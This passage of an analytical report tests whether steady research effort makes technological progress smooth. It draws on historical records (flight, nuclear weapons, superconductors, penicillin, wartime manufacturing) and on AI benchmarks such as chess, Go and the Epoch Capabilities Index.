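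Comparing these records is useful because they depend on much of the same technology. Between 1913 and 1934, the airspeed record rose about 3.5-fold, while the fastest Atlantic crossing improved by only 31% between 1919 and 1937. Some of the later jumps in the Atlantic record probably happened because it had lagged behind what aircraft could already do. But the racing planes that set airspeed records couldn't carry enough fuel to cross the ocean, so the range requirement may also explain part of the difference. The Atlantic record's slower early growth also made it easier for a later gain to count as a discontinuity.

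### Neglect, a threshold or a change of use?

Jet-powered cars help to separate these explanations. Engineers developed jet engines for aircraft, and enthusiasts then put them in cars to break land speed records. Unlike an aircraft, which had to be able to cross the Atlantic before it could set a crossing record, a jet car can set a record as soon as it is slightly faster than the best car with driven wheels. If moving a technology to a new use were enough to cause a large jump, jet cars should have caused one. But AI Impacts (2019) found no discontinuity in land speed records when it used a single linear trend, and only four, each equal to 12 to 25 years of progress at the previous rate, when it split the series into several trends.

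| Case | Effort on the newcomer | Change of use? | Minimum requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cable, 1858 | High on land, low at sea | Partly, from land to sea | About 2,000 miles of working cable | Large jump |
| Flight, 1919 | High after wartime growth | Yes, from bombing | About 1,600 miles of range | Large jump |
| Missile, 1957 | Very high | No | Range, which requires speed | Large jump |
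| Jet cars, 1960s | High on engines, low on cars | Yes, from aircraft | None | Faster growth, at most small jumps |

The threshold is the best of the three explanations because it is present in every case with a large jump and absent from the one without. Neglect doesn't fit the missile, which governments funded heavily. A change of use doesn't fit it either, since engineers designed the R-7 to reach another continent. But these are only four cases, and all were famous before anyone sorted them this way.

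A change of use still makes a large jump more likely when there is a threshold, because a technology can improve for years in its old use before it enters the new one. More effort on the old technology does nothing to prevent this. More effort on the newcomer can make the jump larger if it raises speed faster than range, or smaller and earlier if it mainly extends range, because the newcomer then crosses the Atlantic sooner and with less of a lead. A missile's speed and range can't be separated, so extra money could make the jump happen sooner but couldn't divide it into small steps.

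## Examine sudden surges of effort

Missiles had enormous budgets in the 1950s, but their speed across the Atlantic still jumped. If sudden surges of effort cause jumps, such cases don't count against a claim about sustained effort. The Second World War is the best period for testing whether surges cause jumps, because governments raised spending on weapons, electronics and medicine many times over within a few years.

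### How big a jump can a surge cause by speed alone?

Suppose a surge makes progress $k$ times as fast for $T$ years, and the public sees only the final result. Under the AI Impacts rule, the size of the jump is

$$J = kT - T = (k-1)T$$

To cause a 100-year jump, a five-year programme would need to make progress at 21 times the previous rate. That would probably take more than 21 times the effort, since extra teams tend to duplicate each other's work. A tenfold speed-up would cause a 45-year jump. A surge of effort could therefore explain a jump of a few decades, but a jump of several hundred years almost certainly needs another cause.

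Bringing an advance forward also adds little to its score under this rule. One that arrives 30 years early scores only 30 years more than it would have on time.

### Nuclear weapons

The first nuclear weapons raised explosive power per unit of weight from about 2 to about 4,500 times that of TNT. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that this jump equaled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate on an exponential trend, and more than 3,000 years on the other trends it tried. Earlier progress was so slow that an explosive 13% better than the record would have counted as about 100 years of progress. The more than 2,000-fold increase in power is therefore better evidence of how unusual the bomb was than the number of years.

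Three things could have caused the jump: new physics, the critical mass that a chain reaction needs, and the money.

Nuclear physics made a very large jump in energy per kilogram possible. *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (Grace, 2015) includes a table of energy sources, in which a kilogram of uranium can release about 17 million times as much energy as a kilogram of TNT. The table has nothing between hydrogen, the richest chemical fuel, and the weakest nuclear source, which stores about 4,000 times as much energy per kilogram as hydrogen.

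But the physics didn't determine the size of the jump. Per kilogram, the early plutonium bomb released only about 1/4,000 of the energy that uranium can supply. A bomb that released a thousandth as much energy per kilogram as the plutonium bomb would still have outperformed TNT, so we need to explain why nobody built one first.

Grace's explanation is the critical mass. A bomb with too little nuclear material, or one that holds it together too loosely, produces no nuclear explosion at all, not even a weak one. The writer Gwern objected in a comment that weak nuclear weapons are possible. For example, a bomb made from the plutonium in ordinary reactor fuel may blow itself apart early and "fizzle", with a yield below a kiloton (the energy of a thousand tons of TNT). The American Davy Crockett had a yield of about 10 tons.

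The objection is correct about total yield but matters less for yield per unit of weight. The Davy Crockett's warhead weighed about 23 kg, so it was several hundred times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. A half-kiloton fizzle from a bomb as heavy as the one dropped on Nagasaki would have been about 110 times as powerful, which is still a jump of more than 3,000 years of progress. It is also unclear whether a weaker bomb would have been easier to build in 1945, and if it wasn't, nobody had a reason to build one first.

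The money seems to have affected the date of the jump much more than its size. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, or roughly 1% of one year's American output, spread over several years. About 90% of this paid for factories and nuclear material. According to Grace, around half of the project's cost was spent enriching uranium by several methods at once, and other countries' later programmes were much cheaper. This suggests the United States was paying for speed. A cheaper programme that finished 30 years later would have reduced the jump from about 7,000 years to about 6,970.

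The prospect of a jump may also have caused the surge. Grace compared the bomb to toothpaste sold only by the bucket, so that anyone who wants some has to buy a lot. If governments could have bought weaker nuclear weapons for less, they might have started with a smaller programme. The war also made it more valuable to finish sooner. Grace described these explanations as speculative, and thought it was probably a coincidence that physicists discovered fission just before the largest war in history.

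If Grace is right, a small, steady programme would also have gone from no nuclear weapons to very powerful ones, so the suddenness of the funding doesn't explain the jump. Nuclear weapons would then be a real exception to the idea that sustained effort prevents jumps, though one that depends on an unusual gap in physics.

### The first bombs were not cheap explosives

The cost of an explosion shows no clear jump. The table gives AI Impacts' rough estimates in 2014 dollars.

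| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, around 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, around 1920 | $10,400 |
| Early plutonium bomb, cost of building one more | $16,800 |
| Early plutonium bombs, with the whole programme included | $111,000 |
| Weapons the US planned in 2013 | $400 |

The evidence is weak. The $16,800 figure rests on an anecdote in which a pilot told an admiral that the bomb cost about $25 million. The prices of conventional explosives leave out the cost of the rest of the weapon, and they date from around the First World War, when demand may have pushed them up. AI Impacts also couldn't calculate a jump, because no long price series exists from before 1945. Still, none of this evidence suggests that the first nuclear weapons gave more explosive power per dollar than conventional explosives.

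The $400 figure is also very rough, because some of the planned weapons may be refurbished old ones. If it is about right, the cost fell by a little over 5% a year after 1946, so the large drop in cost came later and may have been gradual.

A surge of effort can by itself make a technology's performance jump without a similar jump in cost-effectiveness. Grace suggests that the United States kept spending more to get the atomic bomb sooner, until the bomb was only about as cost-effective as older weapons. On that account, a slower programme would have saved money, but the surge used up that saving.

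### Superconductors jumped before most of the money arrived

The highest known superconducting temperature was about 4 kelvin in 1911 and still below 30 in the early 1980s. The leading theory seemed to rule out anything much higher. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM's laboratory in Zurich, reported a ceramic that superconducted at 35 kelvin. Early in 1987 another ceramic reached 93. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* puts the first advance at 26 years of progress at the previous rate, and the second at 140 years.

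The field was old and fairly well funded by then. According to *The U.S. Response to High-Temperature Superconductivity* (US Office of Technology Assessment, 1990), American defence agencies had supported it since the late 1940s but had finished or cut back most of their programmes before the discovery. The federal government still spent $40 million on low-temperature superconductors in fiscal year 1987. At a salary of $50,000 per scientist, that equals 800 effective researchers. Many of the older programmes were for devices such as accelerator magnets, generators and sensors, so probably far fewer than 800 people were looking for materials that superconduct at higher temperatures.

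The field then grew quickly:

- **Money.** Federal funding for the new high-temperature materials rose from $45 million in 1987 to about $129 million in 1989. Nearly all of it came from cutting other research. Including low-temperature work, the total rose from $85 million to $187 million.
- **Papers.** Superconductivity papers reached a peak of about 8,500 a year in 1990, according to Physics World, and later fell by about half. Barth and Marx, in *Mapping High-Temperature Superconductors*, counted about 65,000 articles and patents on the main family of new compounds by 2006, almost all from after 1985.

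Most of this growth came too late to explain the jump to 93 kelvin. Researchers found the 93-kelvin superconductor in January 1987, about four months after Bednorz and Müller's paper, and President Reagan didn't announce a federal programme until July. Pendlebury's *On the Crest of a Superconductivity Tsunami* reports several hundred publications in the early months of 1987. The surge that could have caused the jump was therefore a short rush by scientists who mostly already had jobs and laboratories.

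The American Physical Society's account, *Superconductivity at 93K in a New Mixed-Phase Y-Ba-Cu-O Compound System*, credits the discovery to a modest collaboration that was unlikely to beat IBM, Bell Labs and Argonne National Laboratory. Its equipment in Alabama was poorly suited to measuring such a high temperature. Paul Chu, one of the physicists involved, recalled that low-temperature laboratories seldom calibrated their thermometers above 25 kelvin. This suggests that even a field with decades of funding had neglected the temperature range where the jump happened.

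The rush of researchers probably brought the discovery forward, but this can explain only a small part of the jump. The record had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, so the 58-kelvin step from 35 to 93 kelvin equals about 141 years of progress at that rate. If the step had taken 30 years instead of one, it would still have put the record about 111 years ahead of the earlier trend.

More researchers wouldn't necessarily have found intermediate materials first, since the step from one material to another can't be divided as easily as the step between two versions of a machine. Suppose a new family has five undiscovered superconductors, four that work at 50 kelvin and one that works at 93, and all are equally easy to find. The record has a one-in-five chance of going straight to 93, whether the search takes a month or a century. A surge of effort speeds up the search but doesn't change the order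 of the discoveries.

Magnesium diboride shows how much can depend on the order of discoveries. Chemists had known the compound for about half a century before anyone found, largely by chance, that it superconducts at almost 40 kelvin. The record was already far higher by then, in 2001, so the discovery caused no jump. If someone had tested the compound in 1980, it would have beaten the record easily.

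Sustained research after 1987 didn't bring steady progress. The record temperature for superconductivity at normal atmospheric pressure reached 133 kelvin in 1993 and stayed there for 33 years. *Research Team Breaks 33-Year Ambient Pressure Superconductivity Record* (James, 2026) reports that it then rose to 151 kelvin. This 18-kelvin rise wouldn't count as a discontinuity, because it is less than the record would have gained in 33 years at its average rate between 1911 and 1993. The period fits the frequency version of the claim, but mainly because the record hardly rose.

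### Radar and penicillin

Several countries had working radar before 1940, mostly at wavelengths from half a metre to more than ten metres. Shorter wavelengths allow smaller aerials and sharper pictures, but nobody had a powerful enough source of them. In February 1940 John Randall and Harry Boot, two physicists with a British navy contract, built the cavity magnetron, which produced about 400 watts at a wavelength of roughly 10 centimetres. Improved versions soon reached about 10 kilowatts. The American laboratory that developed radar from it opened later that year and eventually employed nearly 4,000 people.

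A small directed project therefore made the central advance, and the largest surge of effort came afterward. Neither survey of jumps measured radar's progress, so radar is weak evidence about either surges or jumps.

The surge in penicillin production was more obvious. In March 1942 a single American patient used half the country's supply. By the spring of 1944 manufacturers had made 2.3 million doses for the invasion of Normandy. But AI Impacts' *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* (2020) found no discontinuity in American deaths from syphilis, one of the main diseases the drug cures. The largest departure from the trend equalled five years of progress and came around 1940, before the drug was available. Reported cases fell by about 80% over fifteen years, again without a discontinuity, although those figures start only in 1941.

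Syphilis can kill decades after infection, so deaths are a poor measure of a sudden improvement in its treatment. The treatment changed much faster than the death rate. Arsenic and bismuth cured more than 90% of patients who completed the course, but the course took about a year and had serious side effects, and perhaps only a quarter of patients received enough of it. That implies a cure for roughly 23% of those who started. Penicillin took about eight days, and nearly all patients could finish it. In early American results, between 60% and 85% of patients had negative blood tests after 11 months.

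AI Impacts still guessed that penicillin was not a large discontinuity in the overall burden of treatment, because the first arsenic drug, in 1910, had been an enormous improvement over mercury. The guess seems reasonable, but nobody has good yearly figures for that burden. It is clearer that a surge can transform the supply of a product without causing a jump in the outcome people want from it.

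### What happened to costs in American war factories

*Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) studies a surge across a whole economy. American defence spending rose almost 30-fold between 1940 and 1942, and the paper examines how this affected the cost of making weapons and other military goods.

In peacetime, total production grows so steadily that the effects of experience and time are hard to separate, and lower prices also raise sales. The war reduced both problems. Orders depended mainly on what the armed forces needed, and they rose sharply, levelled off and then fell. The researchers could therefore compare months when total production grew quickly with months when it hardly grew. Their main equation is

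$$\Delta \log c = -a - b\,\Delta \log Z$$

Here $c$ is the cost of one unit and $Z$ is the total number made so far. The constant $a$ measures the fall that happens each month regardless of production, and $b$ measures the effect of experience. They estimated both from three sets of data:

| Data | Coverage | Fall for each doubling of total production | Share of the average fall due to time |
|---|---|---|---|
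| Hours of work per unit | 152 aircraft, ships, vehicles and other products, monthly | 14% | 33% |
| Unit cost | 523 products, one early and one late figure each | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 10 indices, monthly from 1942 to 1945 | 7% | 54% |

So experience and time mattered about equally overall. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), the journal version, reaches the same conclusion. The result for contract prices is the least secure, because the effect of experience disappears if each branch of the military has its own time trend.

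Costs seem to have fallen quickly but without an obvious leap. Ford's M-20 armoured car is the clearest example. Production peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the hours needed per car kept falling more or less continuously. Other products were less regular. Experience and time explain only about 13% of the monthly changes in working hours across the first dataset, so there was wide scatter around the trend. The researchers didn't test for jumps, and two figures per product can't show whether the fall between them was steady.

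Park and Magee's warning about missing data applies here too. Hours per unit fell by an average of 6.6% a month on a logarithmic scale, enough to more than halve them in a year. If hours had been falling by 3% a year before the war, one such year would equal about 26 years of earlier progress. A historian with only one figure each for 1942 and 1943 would record a 25-year discontinuity, even though monthly figures would show no sudden jump.

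The study provides much less evidence about research, because Lafond and colleagues couldn't find monthly research spending for each product. The estimated effect of experience may partly reflect research that grew alongside production, and the time trend may include research too. In the labour data, that trend lowers hours by more than 20% a year, far faster than normal peacetime progress, so it probably includes new machinery and other effects of the war itself.

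Factories were also mostly making fixed designs. Boeing's B-17 bomber, for instance, changed little after the first 134 of nearly 7,000 aircraft. Much military research aimed at better weapons, which could raise the cost of each unit while improving its performance. The results show that a surge in orders can speed up manufacturing without an obvious leap in cost, but not whether a surge in research causes jumps in what a technology can do.

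### Discoveries often came before the surges

In the four cases with a new technology, a discovery came before the largest increase in effort. Physicists discovered fission before the Manhattan Project, and Bednorz and Müller published their superconductivity result before thousands of scientists began working on ceramics. The magnetron was invented before the United States set up its big radar laboratory, and doctors had tested penicillin on patients before the rush to mass-produce it.

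A discovery can therefore cause both the surge and the jump. A survey of famous jumps would often find a rise in spending, even if the extra money only changed when the jumps happened.

A better test would start with a list of sudden budget increases and check what happened to the metric afterwards. The list should include surges that began for political reasons, without a recent breakthrough. The American campaign against cancer, which began in 1971, is one candidate. If such surges rarely produced jumps, defenders of the claim would have little reason to limit it to sustained effort, and they could no longer attribute jumps that contradict it to a sudden rise in spending.

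## Rule out other explanations

Heavily researched technologies could appear to improve more smoothly than neglected ones even if research effort did nothing to smooth progress. They tend to be older, to have better records and to be manufactured year after year, and any of these could produce the pattern. Most such biases favour the claim, but the extra attention that famous fields attract probably works against it.

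### Sparse records

Suppose a metric grows by 1% a year for a century and then by 10% a year, with no sudden step. Each year of the faster growth is worth

$$\frac{\ln 1.10}{\ln 1.01} \approx 9.6$$

years of progress at the old rate. If someone takes a reading every year, the first one after the change is about 9 years ahead of the old trend, after subtracting the year that passed. That doesn't count as a discontinuity, and later yearly readings score slightly less because the average growth rate has begun to rise. But if the first reading comes 20 years after the change, it is about 172 years ahead and counts as large. In this example, a gap of two years is enough to create a discontinuity, and a gap of 12 years is enough to create a large one.

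Noise has a similar effect. Suppose a price follows the random-walk model with the same average improvement and volatility as primary aluminium (0.022 and 0.080 a year). If the price is recorded every year, it would move at least ten years ahead of the trend between one reading and the next about once in 330 years. If it is recorded every ten years, this would happen about twice a century, even though the price history is the same.

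Sparse data seem to explain the apparent jumps in AI Impacts' figures for book production, which mostly come once a century. The figures contain five discontinuities of 23 to 180 years, and the one after the printing press isn't much larger than the others. Grace judged none of them robust, because a noisy series with one reading every hundred years will sometimes be a hundred years ahead of the best guess. In about a third of the survey's 88 discontinuities, the previous record was more than ten years old. Some of those gaps were real pauses in progress, but others may reflect missing data.

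Sparse records can make steady progress look like a jump. This can favour the claim, because well-funded fields usually have denser records, with more laboratories and companies publishing results. But sparse records can also hide a jump. If a metric makes 50 years of progress at the previous rate all at once and then doesn't improve for 50 years, one reading before the jump and another at the end of the flat period will show no discontinuity.

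To check whether the spacing of the records explains the difference, the researcher can thin out the dense series until their readings are as far apart as those in the sparse ones, then count the jumps again. The result may depend on which years remain, so the researcher should repeat the count for every possible starting year. If neglected technologies still have more jumps, spacing can't be the whole explanation.

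### Effort may follow steady progress

Investors can look at a technology's record before they decide whether to fund it. Suppose 50 fields improve smoothly and 50 erratically, and funding has no effect on how smoothly they improve. If investors put large sums into 40 of the smooth fields and 10 of the erratic ones, 80% of the heavily researched fields will be smooth, compared with 20% of the rest.

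Economists have described several ways progress could attract effort. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) notes that high cumulative production can indicate that a product is profitable, which draws more effort to improve it. Lafond and colleagues cite a related argument that growing production raises expected future sales, giving companies a reason to spend more on research.

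Investors' choices might explain why fast-improving technologies have more volatile costs. Farmer and Lafond suggest there could be a trade-off between risk and return, as in finance. If investors support a technology with volatile costs only when it improves quickly, then faster improvement will go with more volatile costs among the technologies that survive, for reasons that have little to do with how researchers work.

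Some evidence suggests that steady trends don't need steadily growing effort. Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, found that an exponential trend over time fitted performance well in all 28 fields they studied. In fewer than half of them, the number of patents fitted performance equally well. This makes it less likely that a simple feedback between effort and progress explains the long-run trends. But a curve can fit decades of data well and still miss large swings in individual years, so the result is only weak evidence about smoothness.

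The best check is to compare when a field's volatility fell with when its budget grew. If volatility was already low in the ten years before the budget grew, the extra money can't have caused it. Researchers should also avoid measuring effort after a jump. Someone who judged lasers by their 1970 budget would conclude that a heavily researched technology had jumped, and would wrongly count lasers as evidence against the claim.

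### The age of the field

Older fields often have more researchers, and they may also improve more smoothly for other reasons. Park and Magee describe a widely held theory that technologies go through cycles, in which a breakthrough disrupts the field, companies settle on a standard design, and small improvements follow until the next breakthrough. The standard design also gives companies something worth spending money on. Effort and smooth progress would then occur together because both depend on the field's stage.

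In a hypothetical example, 20% of young fields and 5% of old ones have a jump in a given period, whatever their funding. If 80% of the heavily researched fields are old and 80% of the neglected ones are young, jumps will occur in 8% of the first group and 17% of the second. An observer could easily attribute this difference to research effort, although it comes entirely from the fields' ages.

It isn't clear that age matters this much. Sempere's dates for first discontinuities cover only technologies that had a big discontinuity, so they can't show whether young fields have more jumps than old ones.

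A fair comparison would match fields by the number of years since the first working version. Old, neglected technologies are an especially useful test. If candle making and bladed weapons have improved as smoothly as equally old fields with large budgets, age explains the smoothness better than effort does. Fields that lose funding as they get older are also useful, because age and effort then change in opposite directions. Progress in these fields should become less smooth if the claim is right, but not if age is the explanation.

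### Broad metrics average over many parts

If a price index is a simple average of 20 products that start at the same price, and one of them suddenly halves in price, the index falls by only 2.5%. Broad metrics like this are common in large, well-funded industries, while a neglected technology may have a record for just one product. Comparing the two would favour the claim by making progress in the well-funded industry look smoother.

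A broad category makes progress look smoother only if the metric is an average or a total, because a record tracks only the best example. Suppose 20 types of vehicle compete for a speed record and one of them suddenly doubles its speed. If that puts it ahead of the others, the record jumps, even though the other 19 types didn't improve.

Grace gives an example from altitude records. In 1957 scientists used a rocket to send small pellets away from the Earth. AI Impacts counted the distance the pellets would have travelled in a day, which put them about 35 years ahead of the trend for all human-made objects. Grace suggests they would have been less surprising to someone who had followed only liquid-fuel rockets, so the narrower metric might have looked smoother in this case.

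Intuitively, metrics should also be smoother if they depend on more parts. Grace would expect the energy density of fuel to jump more than the power of engines, and engine power to jump more than the speed of cars. But the survey's eight trends related to basic physics weren't especially jumpy, which is some evidence against this.

Researchers can check for the effect of breadth by using two metrics for every technology, one for a finished product and one for an important component. If the heavily researched technologies show smoother improvement in their products but not in their components, the difference is probably due to averaging over parts. Researchers should also avoid comparing averages with records.

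### Which products have cost records

Only products that stayed in production for years have long cost series. These series leave out one-off projects such as the George Washington Bridge, products that failed quickly, and much of the period before a successful product went on sale.

Lafond and colleagues had to estimate how many units companies had made before the records began. They assumed that production had grown at the same average rate before that point as after it. For solar modules, this implied earlier output of nearly three times the first recorded year's production. For milk, whose production grew by less than 1% a year, the figure was over a hundred times. These series are therefore a poor guide to how costs behaved when the products were new.

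Their database also came from published experience curves rather than a representative sample. Researchers have more reason to publish such a curve when costs fall fairly regularly, so products with erratic costs are probably missing. Many of the chemical series come from a 1972 book by the Boston Consulting Group, which had helped popularize experience curves.

Nuclear electricity shows what a selection rule can remove. Farmer and Lafond left it out of their main analysis because its costs had not fallen. In their data, its volatility was 0.22, close to the 0.24 for transistors, but its costs rose by an average of 0.13 a year on a logarithmic scale. Nuclear power received a lot of research, so omitting it makes heavily researched technologies look more successful and more regular than they were. (New safety requirements may account for part of the increase.)

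If researchers compare these cost series with one-off records such as the tallest building or longest bridge, the selection of data biases the result towards the claim. Within the cost data, the direction of the bias is less certain, because neglected products are also among those missing. To check, researchers should choose the technologies before looking for data, then report which ones lack usable records. They can then test whether the result would hold if, for example, half of the missing technologies had improved in jumps.

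### Some technologies are easier to improve in small steps

Engineers can make a transistor slightly smaller or a ship slightly longer, but they can't gradually turn one superconducting material into another. Companies may put more money into technologies that can be improved gradually because they can sell each small improvement. Physical differences would then determine both the research effort and the smoothness, so the comparison would favour the claim even if research effort had no effect on smoothness.

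Other technologies depend on materials whose prices research does little to control. According to Farmer and Lafond, coal costs about the same after inflation as it did in 1890, although its price has varied by a factor of about three over 150 years. Comparing coal with solar modules, which are manufactured from fairly abundant materials, therefore gives only weak evidence about the effect of research effort.

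Physical differences between technologies may also affect how fast they improve on average. Singh and colleagues used patents to estimate the improvement rates of 1,757 technologies, which ranged from 1.9% a year for mechanical hair-removal and wrinkle devices to 229% for network-management software. At the top rate, an advance made one year after the last record would have to beat it several hundred thousand-fold to count as a discontinuity. A survey that measures jumps in years of progress would therefore almost never find one in such software, however much or little it was researched.

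Matching technologies by speed would remove some of this bias, but it can't account for every physical difference. Comparing the same technology in periods of high and low effort is better, because its physics stays roughly the same, at least until engineers adopt a completely different method.

### Famous fields get searched harder

AI Impacts offered cash for examples of jumps, and Discover, a popular science magazine, told its readers about the offer. People are more likely to suggest a jump in a technology they have heard of. If famous fields also receive more research, the examples will include a larger share of those fields' jumps, making the claim look weaker than it is.

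AI Impacts looked at cotton gins because of Eli Whitney's famous 1793 gin. It scored that gin as a discontinuity of about 23 years on an exponential trend, but the data were too poor for the result to count as robust. Two obscure earlier gins seem to have produced much larger jumps, although missing records could explain those jumps. The researchers might never have looked at either one if Whitney's gin had not drawn them to the topic.

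Grace's impression was that a technology's fame is also only loosely connected to whether it jumped, and the contrast between nuclear weapons and penicillin suggests the same. The survey found many discontinuities where the researchers weren't particularly looking for them, so further work on obscure fields would probably find more.

Researchers could reduce the bias by spending the same number of hours on each technology. They could then double the time for a random tenth of the technologies and check whether they find more additional jumps in obscure fields than in famous ones.

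### A study that could separate the explanations

Singh and colleagues' list of 1,757 technologies would be a reasonable starting point, because the technologies weren't chosen for having improved in jumps. The list would miss anything that predates the patent system, but the main difficulty is that researchers have reliable measurements of long-run improvement for only about 30 technologies, which account for less than 15% of US patents. Singh and colleagues note that such measurements are especially rare in software and clinical medicine.

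The study could work as follows:

1. Choose technologies at random, with equal numbers from the top and bottom thirds by patent count. This is only a rough way to make sure the sample includes both busy and neglected fields.
2. Before collecting any performance data, choose one product metric and one component metric for each technology, and define the boundaries of the field.
3. Have one team score directed effort in each decade while a separate team collects the performance data. Neither sees the other's results until both have finished.
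4. Use readings at the same interval for every technology, such as every five years, and take them on the same date each year where possible. Yearly averages make prices look smoother. If a price follows a random walk during the year, averaging lowers its measured volatility by about 18%.
5. Compare technologies of similar age and speed, then compare each technology with itself in decades of higher and lower effort.
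6. Analyse separately the cases where funding changed for outside reasons, such as a general budget cut, the end of a war or a change of government.

The sixth step is the best protection against reverse causation. Lafond and colleagues used wartime demand as an outside change to study production costs, but there doesn't seem to be a similar study of research funding and jumps. Even an outside change needs care, because a government that cuts its research budget may protect the fields it considers most promising.

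### How many technologies it would need

Judging from the two surveys of jumps, perhaps a tenth of technologies ever have a large robust discontinuity. Suppose the true figures are 15% of neglected technologies and 5% of heavily researched ones. A study would need about 140 technologies in each group to have an 80% chance of finding the difference at the usual 5% significance level. On average, only about 28 of those 280 technologies would have a large robust discontinuity, 21 of them neglected.

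This assumes that the effort labels are correct, that the records cover each technology's whole history, and that jumps in different technologies are independent. The number rises quickly if the effect is smaller or the data are worse:

| Assumption | Neglected technologies with a jump | Heavily researched technologies with a jump | Total needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold difference | 15% | 5% | 280 |
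| Twofold difference | 13.3% | 6.7% | 630 |
| 1.5-fold difference | 12% | 8% | 1,760 |
| Threefold difference, a quarter of labels wrong | 12.5% | 7.5% | 1,130 |
| Threefold difference, records catch a third of the jumps | 5% | 1.7% | 910 |

Detecting a 1.5-fold difference would take slightly more technologies than Singh and colleagues have on their whole list. If only half of the chosen technologies had usable records, getting the 280 in the first row would mean investigating 560.

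Comparing each technology with itself would rule out most of the permanent physical differences between fields as an explanation, but it wouldn't much reduce the number of technologies needed. Suppose every technology spent half its history with high effort and half with low effort, and that jumps were three times as common in the low-effort half. To have the same 80% chance of finding the difference, the study would need about 29 jumps, and therefore about 290 technologies.

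Volatility would be much easier to study than jumps, because it can be measured in every technology, including those without a jump. In Lafond and colleagues' cost data, the eight technologies that improved by about 0.10 to 0.12 a year varied only moderately in volatility. If that spread is typical, about 70 technologies improving at similar speeds would be enough to detect whether heavily researched ones are 20% less volatile. Volatility is therefore a sensible place to start, but it mostly reflects ordinary years, and a technology that is steady in those years could still have a rare, very large jump.

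## Apply the test to AI progress

Progress in AI is unusually well recorded, and the field includes both long-studied problems and ones that hardly anyone had worked on until recently. Chess and Go make a good historical comparison because programmers had competed over chess for decades and mostly left Go alone. The period since 2023 is harder to judge because far more money is involved and progress is so fast that measuring jumps in years of earlier progress hardly works.

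### Chess and Go

Chess programs produced one of the smoothest series in AI Impacts' survey, with one point about four years ahead of the trend. On an older page, AI Impacts reported a 2007 jump of a bit over five years, which is probably the same outlier.

Go had received much less work. Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky discussed both games in September 2021, several years after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat top human players. Christiano thought DeepMind could improve so much on earlier programs because there had been "extremely little investment" in Go.

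Christiano first measured the gain in stones, the unit Go players use for differences in strength. Programs had gained about one stone a year since 1980. The first AlphaGo was four or five stones better than the best programs of about four years earlier, so it was roughly on trend. One of those stones came from extra computing power. DeepMind's best later system added about eight more stones. Christiano estimated that it was 7 to 10 stones ahead of the trend, with about three of those due to computing power, and that DeepMind was five or six years ahead.

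Yudkowsky distrusted this metric because someone looking back could keep trying metrics until the leap looked predictable. He thought the obvious choice was Elo, a rating system in which a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four, and he asked what the chess graph would look like in pawn handicaps. Christiano replied that a stone here just meant a fixed difference in Elo, and that the graph of earlier Go progress dated from 2014, before AlphaGo.

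Christiano then redid the sum in Elo. Earlier programs had gained about 200 points a year, and DeepMind's best system was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, five years before:

$$J = \frac{3200}{200} - 5 = 11 \text{ years}$$

At least two of those years came from extra computing power during play, and ratings based on a system's games against itself tend to exaggerate differences at the top. Christiano lowered the figure to between seven and nine years, then settled on ten as a best guess.

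The choice of metric therefore had a modest effect. Before any allowance for computing power, stones gave a lead of 7 to 10 years and Elo gave 11. AI Impacts' rule wouldn't make that allowance, because it measures how well a program plays, whatever the cause. But the rule also compares each record with the previous one. From the first AlphaGo to the best system, DeepMind gained about nine years' worth of progress in two years, over several versions. A list of records that skips those versions has a ten-year discontinuity, which may disappear if they are included.

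The two games fit the claim, since Go, the neglected one, had the larger jump. However, DeepMind put much more engineering into its first prototype than anyone had put into a Go program before, so the extra effort could also explain the jump.

AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest, is a less certain case. The winning error rate had been 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, and AlexNet cut it to 15.3%. An exponential trend through the two earlier results would have reached that rate about five years later, but two results are too few to establish a trend. Many people worked on image recognition, but relatively few of them used neural networks, so whether the field was heavily researched depends on which of the two we count as the field.

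### AI's effort is large but not steady

Under this report's rating scheme, frontier AI would almost certainly get the top score for directed effort. It would probably get the lowest score for steadiness, which goes to fields whose effort more than triples within five years. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, a 15-fold rise over two years. Revenue helps fund research, though it isn't a measure of research spending.

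Recent AI is therefore not a clear example of sustained effort. If AI progress jumps, a defender of the claim can attribute the jump to the surge. Progress without jumps would be some evidence that surges needn't cause them.

### General ability shifted in 2024, then rose steadily

The broadest record is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. It is produced by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The analysis uses data up to 1 September 2026 and fits one line to record-setting "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and another to earlier kinds of model. The line for reasoning models rises by 14 points a year and the other by 6.

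When the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, their line was also about 4.7 points above the older one, or roughly nine months of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' method gives a larger jump, of about two years of progress. The record had risen by only about 3 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and June 2024, and o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, then beat it by 6.6 points.

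No record since then has been more than about six weeks ahead of the reasoning line. Some of this smoothness is expected, because Epoch AI fitted the line to those same records and the index averages many tests. Still, the trend covers 13 record-setting models from three rival companies during a huge expansion of the industry.

Progress may have been less smooth before GPT-4. Epoch AI's older line starts with GPT-4, so it can't show whether GPT-4 was a jump. A version of its predecessor, GPT-3.5, came out three months after GPT-4 and scored 13 points lower, a gap of about two years of progress at the earlier rate. GPT-4 held the record for almost a year, and the model that beat it scored only 0.3 points higher.

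Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is more useful for testing the claim, because it compares metrics that companies had targeted with one they apparently hadn't. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four metrics and checked how well each predicted later results. A one-off jump followed by growth two to three times as fast best described three of the metrics, which covered general ability, software tasks and mathematics. Other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the jump is less certain than the acceleration.

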